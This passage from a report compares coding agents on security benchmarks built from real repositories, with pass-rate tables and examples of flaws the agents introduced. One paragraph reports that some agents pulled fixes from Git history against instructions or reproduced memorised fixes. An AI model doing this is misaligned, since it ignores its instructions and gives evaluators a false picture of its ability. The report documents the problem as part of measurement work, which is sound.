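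Each task starts from a change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. The researchers had an agent take the version before the fix and remove the whole feature around the vulnerable code. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. A third checked whether the request justified every line of the fixed version. If it did not, the researchers removed a larger part of the program and repeated the process. The project's existing tests check whether the code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. Five engineers reviewed the security tests, revised those that fitted the developers' solution too closely, and kept 186 of 200 tasks.

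A feature can depend on the wider code in ways that are easy to miss. One task was to write Django's function for verifying a password. If an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy check so that the login attempt takes the usual time. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately. Attempts with nonexistent usernames took longer, so an attacker could use the timing to find out which usernames existed. This flaw is hard to notice without knowing how the login code handles unknown usernames.

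A task in a large repository can still fail because of an ordinary local omission. In one task from aiohttp-session, the agent had to restore a user's saved session. The function already had the session's creation time and maximum age, which were all the agent needed to reject expired sessions. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro read both values but never compared them, so a stolen session cookie would have worked indefinitely.

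The table gives the functional pass rate followed by the secure pass rate. The models date from 2025.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

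Across the 12 pairings, about 24% of the working code was secure, even though the agents were instructed to follow good security practice. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent wrote the most working code, and 79% of it was exploitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst of the four models at writing working code, but on the tasks that all four could solve, its code was the most secure, at 30.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's was the least secure on those tasks, at 18.3%.

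SusVibes has no version of these tasks without the surrounding project, so we can't tell from the low rates alone whether the project caused them. But Zhao and colleagues do sort the SWE-agent results by the number of files in the official solution. The table pools the four models, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Files in the official solution | Outputs | Working | Working and secure | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
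|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 520 | 204 | 58 | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| Two or more | 224 | 45 | 10 | 20% | 4% | 22% |

The secure pass rate fell by more than half when the solution covered several files, mostly because fewer of the agents' outputs worked. Even if the share of working outputs that were secure had stayed at 28%, the secure pass rate would have fallen to about 6%. The drop in that share to 22% could easily be due to chance, since only 45 outputs from multi-file tasks worked. Solutions with more files may also differ in length and type of weakness. As in LSCBench, larger tasks reduced the amount of working code much more clearly than its security.

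### More security advice

Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger kinds of advice on SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In the first, the agent read a list of every type of weakness in the benchmark and chose the ones relevant to its task before writing code. In the second, the researchers told it which type the hidden tests would check.

| Advice | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
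|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Correct weakness given | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Both kinds of advice raised the secure share, but the secure pass rate rose by only five or six tasks out of 186. Some exploitable solutions became secure, but some secure solutions stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes concentrated on security and overlooked ordinary requirements.

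The agent listed about seven types of weakness per task, although most tasks have only one. The list included the right type about two thirds of the time when the agent's code was secure, and 56% of the time when the code worked but was exploitable, so identifying the right type was far from enough to make the code secure.

### Newer agents on the same tasks

The strongest agents of late 2026 do much better on SusVibes than those in the original experiment. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs new agents on the earlier 200-task version of the benchmark and excludes a few tasks with overly strict tests from the scores. The rows up to April come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the September results come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

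| Reported in 2026 | Agent and model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
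| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

The best secure share roughly tripled between the February and September rows, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Even so, more than half of the working code from even the best agents still failed the security tests. Agents also improved at writing working code and at writing secure code at different times. With GPT-5.5, Cursor produced as much working code as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, but more than twice as much secure code.

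An agent with access to the whole repository can also find the answer there. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that some agents recovered fixes from a project's Git history despite instructions not to, and that others reproduced published fixes from their training data. Endor Labs uses software and a language model to identify both kinds of case and counts them as failures. Counting them as failures lowered Claude Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4%, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). Any missed cases would make an agent look better at reasoning about a codebase than it is.

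The correction can also distort the secure share. In November, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that the company had removed 63 solutions that the model recalled from training. The two pass rates in the title imply that 57% of the remaining working code was secure. That share is much higher than Fable 5.1's, but it covers a smaller and different selection of tasks because so many solutions were removed. The secure pass rate, 36.9%, was the same for both models.

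The program around the model can affect the security of its code as much as switching to a new model. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that Claude Fable 5 had a secure pass rate of 29% in Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code. It's unclear whether Cursor helped the model find better evidence or just prompted it differently.

One task shows how searching can lead to a secure solution. Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in a home, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data (CVE-2018-21019). The old code served the log as a static file. Before changing anything, Claude Fable 5.1 read the program's authentication code and its handler for static files. It learned from another file, which nobody had pointed it to, that static files skip the login check. It then served the log through a page that requires a login. No other agent on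 Endor Labs' leaderboard had solved this task securely.

This example is good evidence that an agent can find a distant rule, but it can't show how much recent progress comes from better searching. More searching doesn't reliably make code more secure. Compagna counted an average of 75 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 5 and 42 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the higher secure pass rate. Newer models may also be improving because they think of more attacks while they write code.

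### Back to the change that caused the vulnerability

SusVibes, SecRepoBench and CASE-Bench start from the code as it stood just before a vulnerability was fixed. By then the vulnerable code may be years old, and developers may have written other code around it. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts agents in the position of the developer who introduced the vulnerability.

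To find the right moment, they traced the lines changed by each fix back to the change that had probably introduced the flaw. They then ran the attack on the versions before and after that change, and kept the case only if the attack worked on just the later version. Of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, 254 passed this test. After further checks, 105 tasks from 41 projects remained.

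The agent receives the repository as it was before the flawed change, along with a roughly 200-word description of what the developer was trying to add. The developers' changes averaged 42.5 lines across 1.9 files. The agent's code counts as working if the project's tests give the same results as with the developer's version. It counts as secure if the original attack fails and the static analysis tool Semgrep gives no new warnings.

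SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, writing working code on 46.7% of the tasks and working, secure code on 23.8%, so about half of its working code was secure. Claude Code and Codex wrote working code on 48.6% and 46.7% of the tasks, but more of their working code was vulnerable or raised an alarm than SWE-agent's. The average secure pass rate for 15 pairings of agents and models was 11.6%.

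The Semgrep condition makes these rates somewhat too low. The researchers reviewed 120 flagged programs by hand and found that about half had no security problem and only 11.4% were definitely vulnerable. However, only 4.9% of all outputs worked and resisted the attack but were flagged by Semgrep, so false alarms can't explain most of the failures.

How an agent reads the repository visibly affected its results. In one task from HarfBuzz, a library for arranging text, Aider tried to load 13 files at once, exceeded the model's context limit and produced nothing. SWE-agent and OpenHands, using the same model, read files as they needed them and wrote secure solutions. Aider's average secure pass rate was 6.7%, less than half that of the other two. It had done much better on SecRepoBench, where the task specifies which function to complete.

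These results can't show whether agents are more or less careful than human programmers, because every task is a change in which a developer made a security mistake. The developers' secure pass rate is therefore zero by design.

No known study of AI-written code in real projects separates flaws within one function from flaws that span several files.
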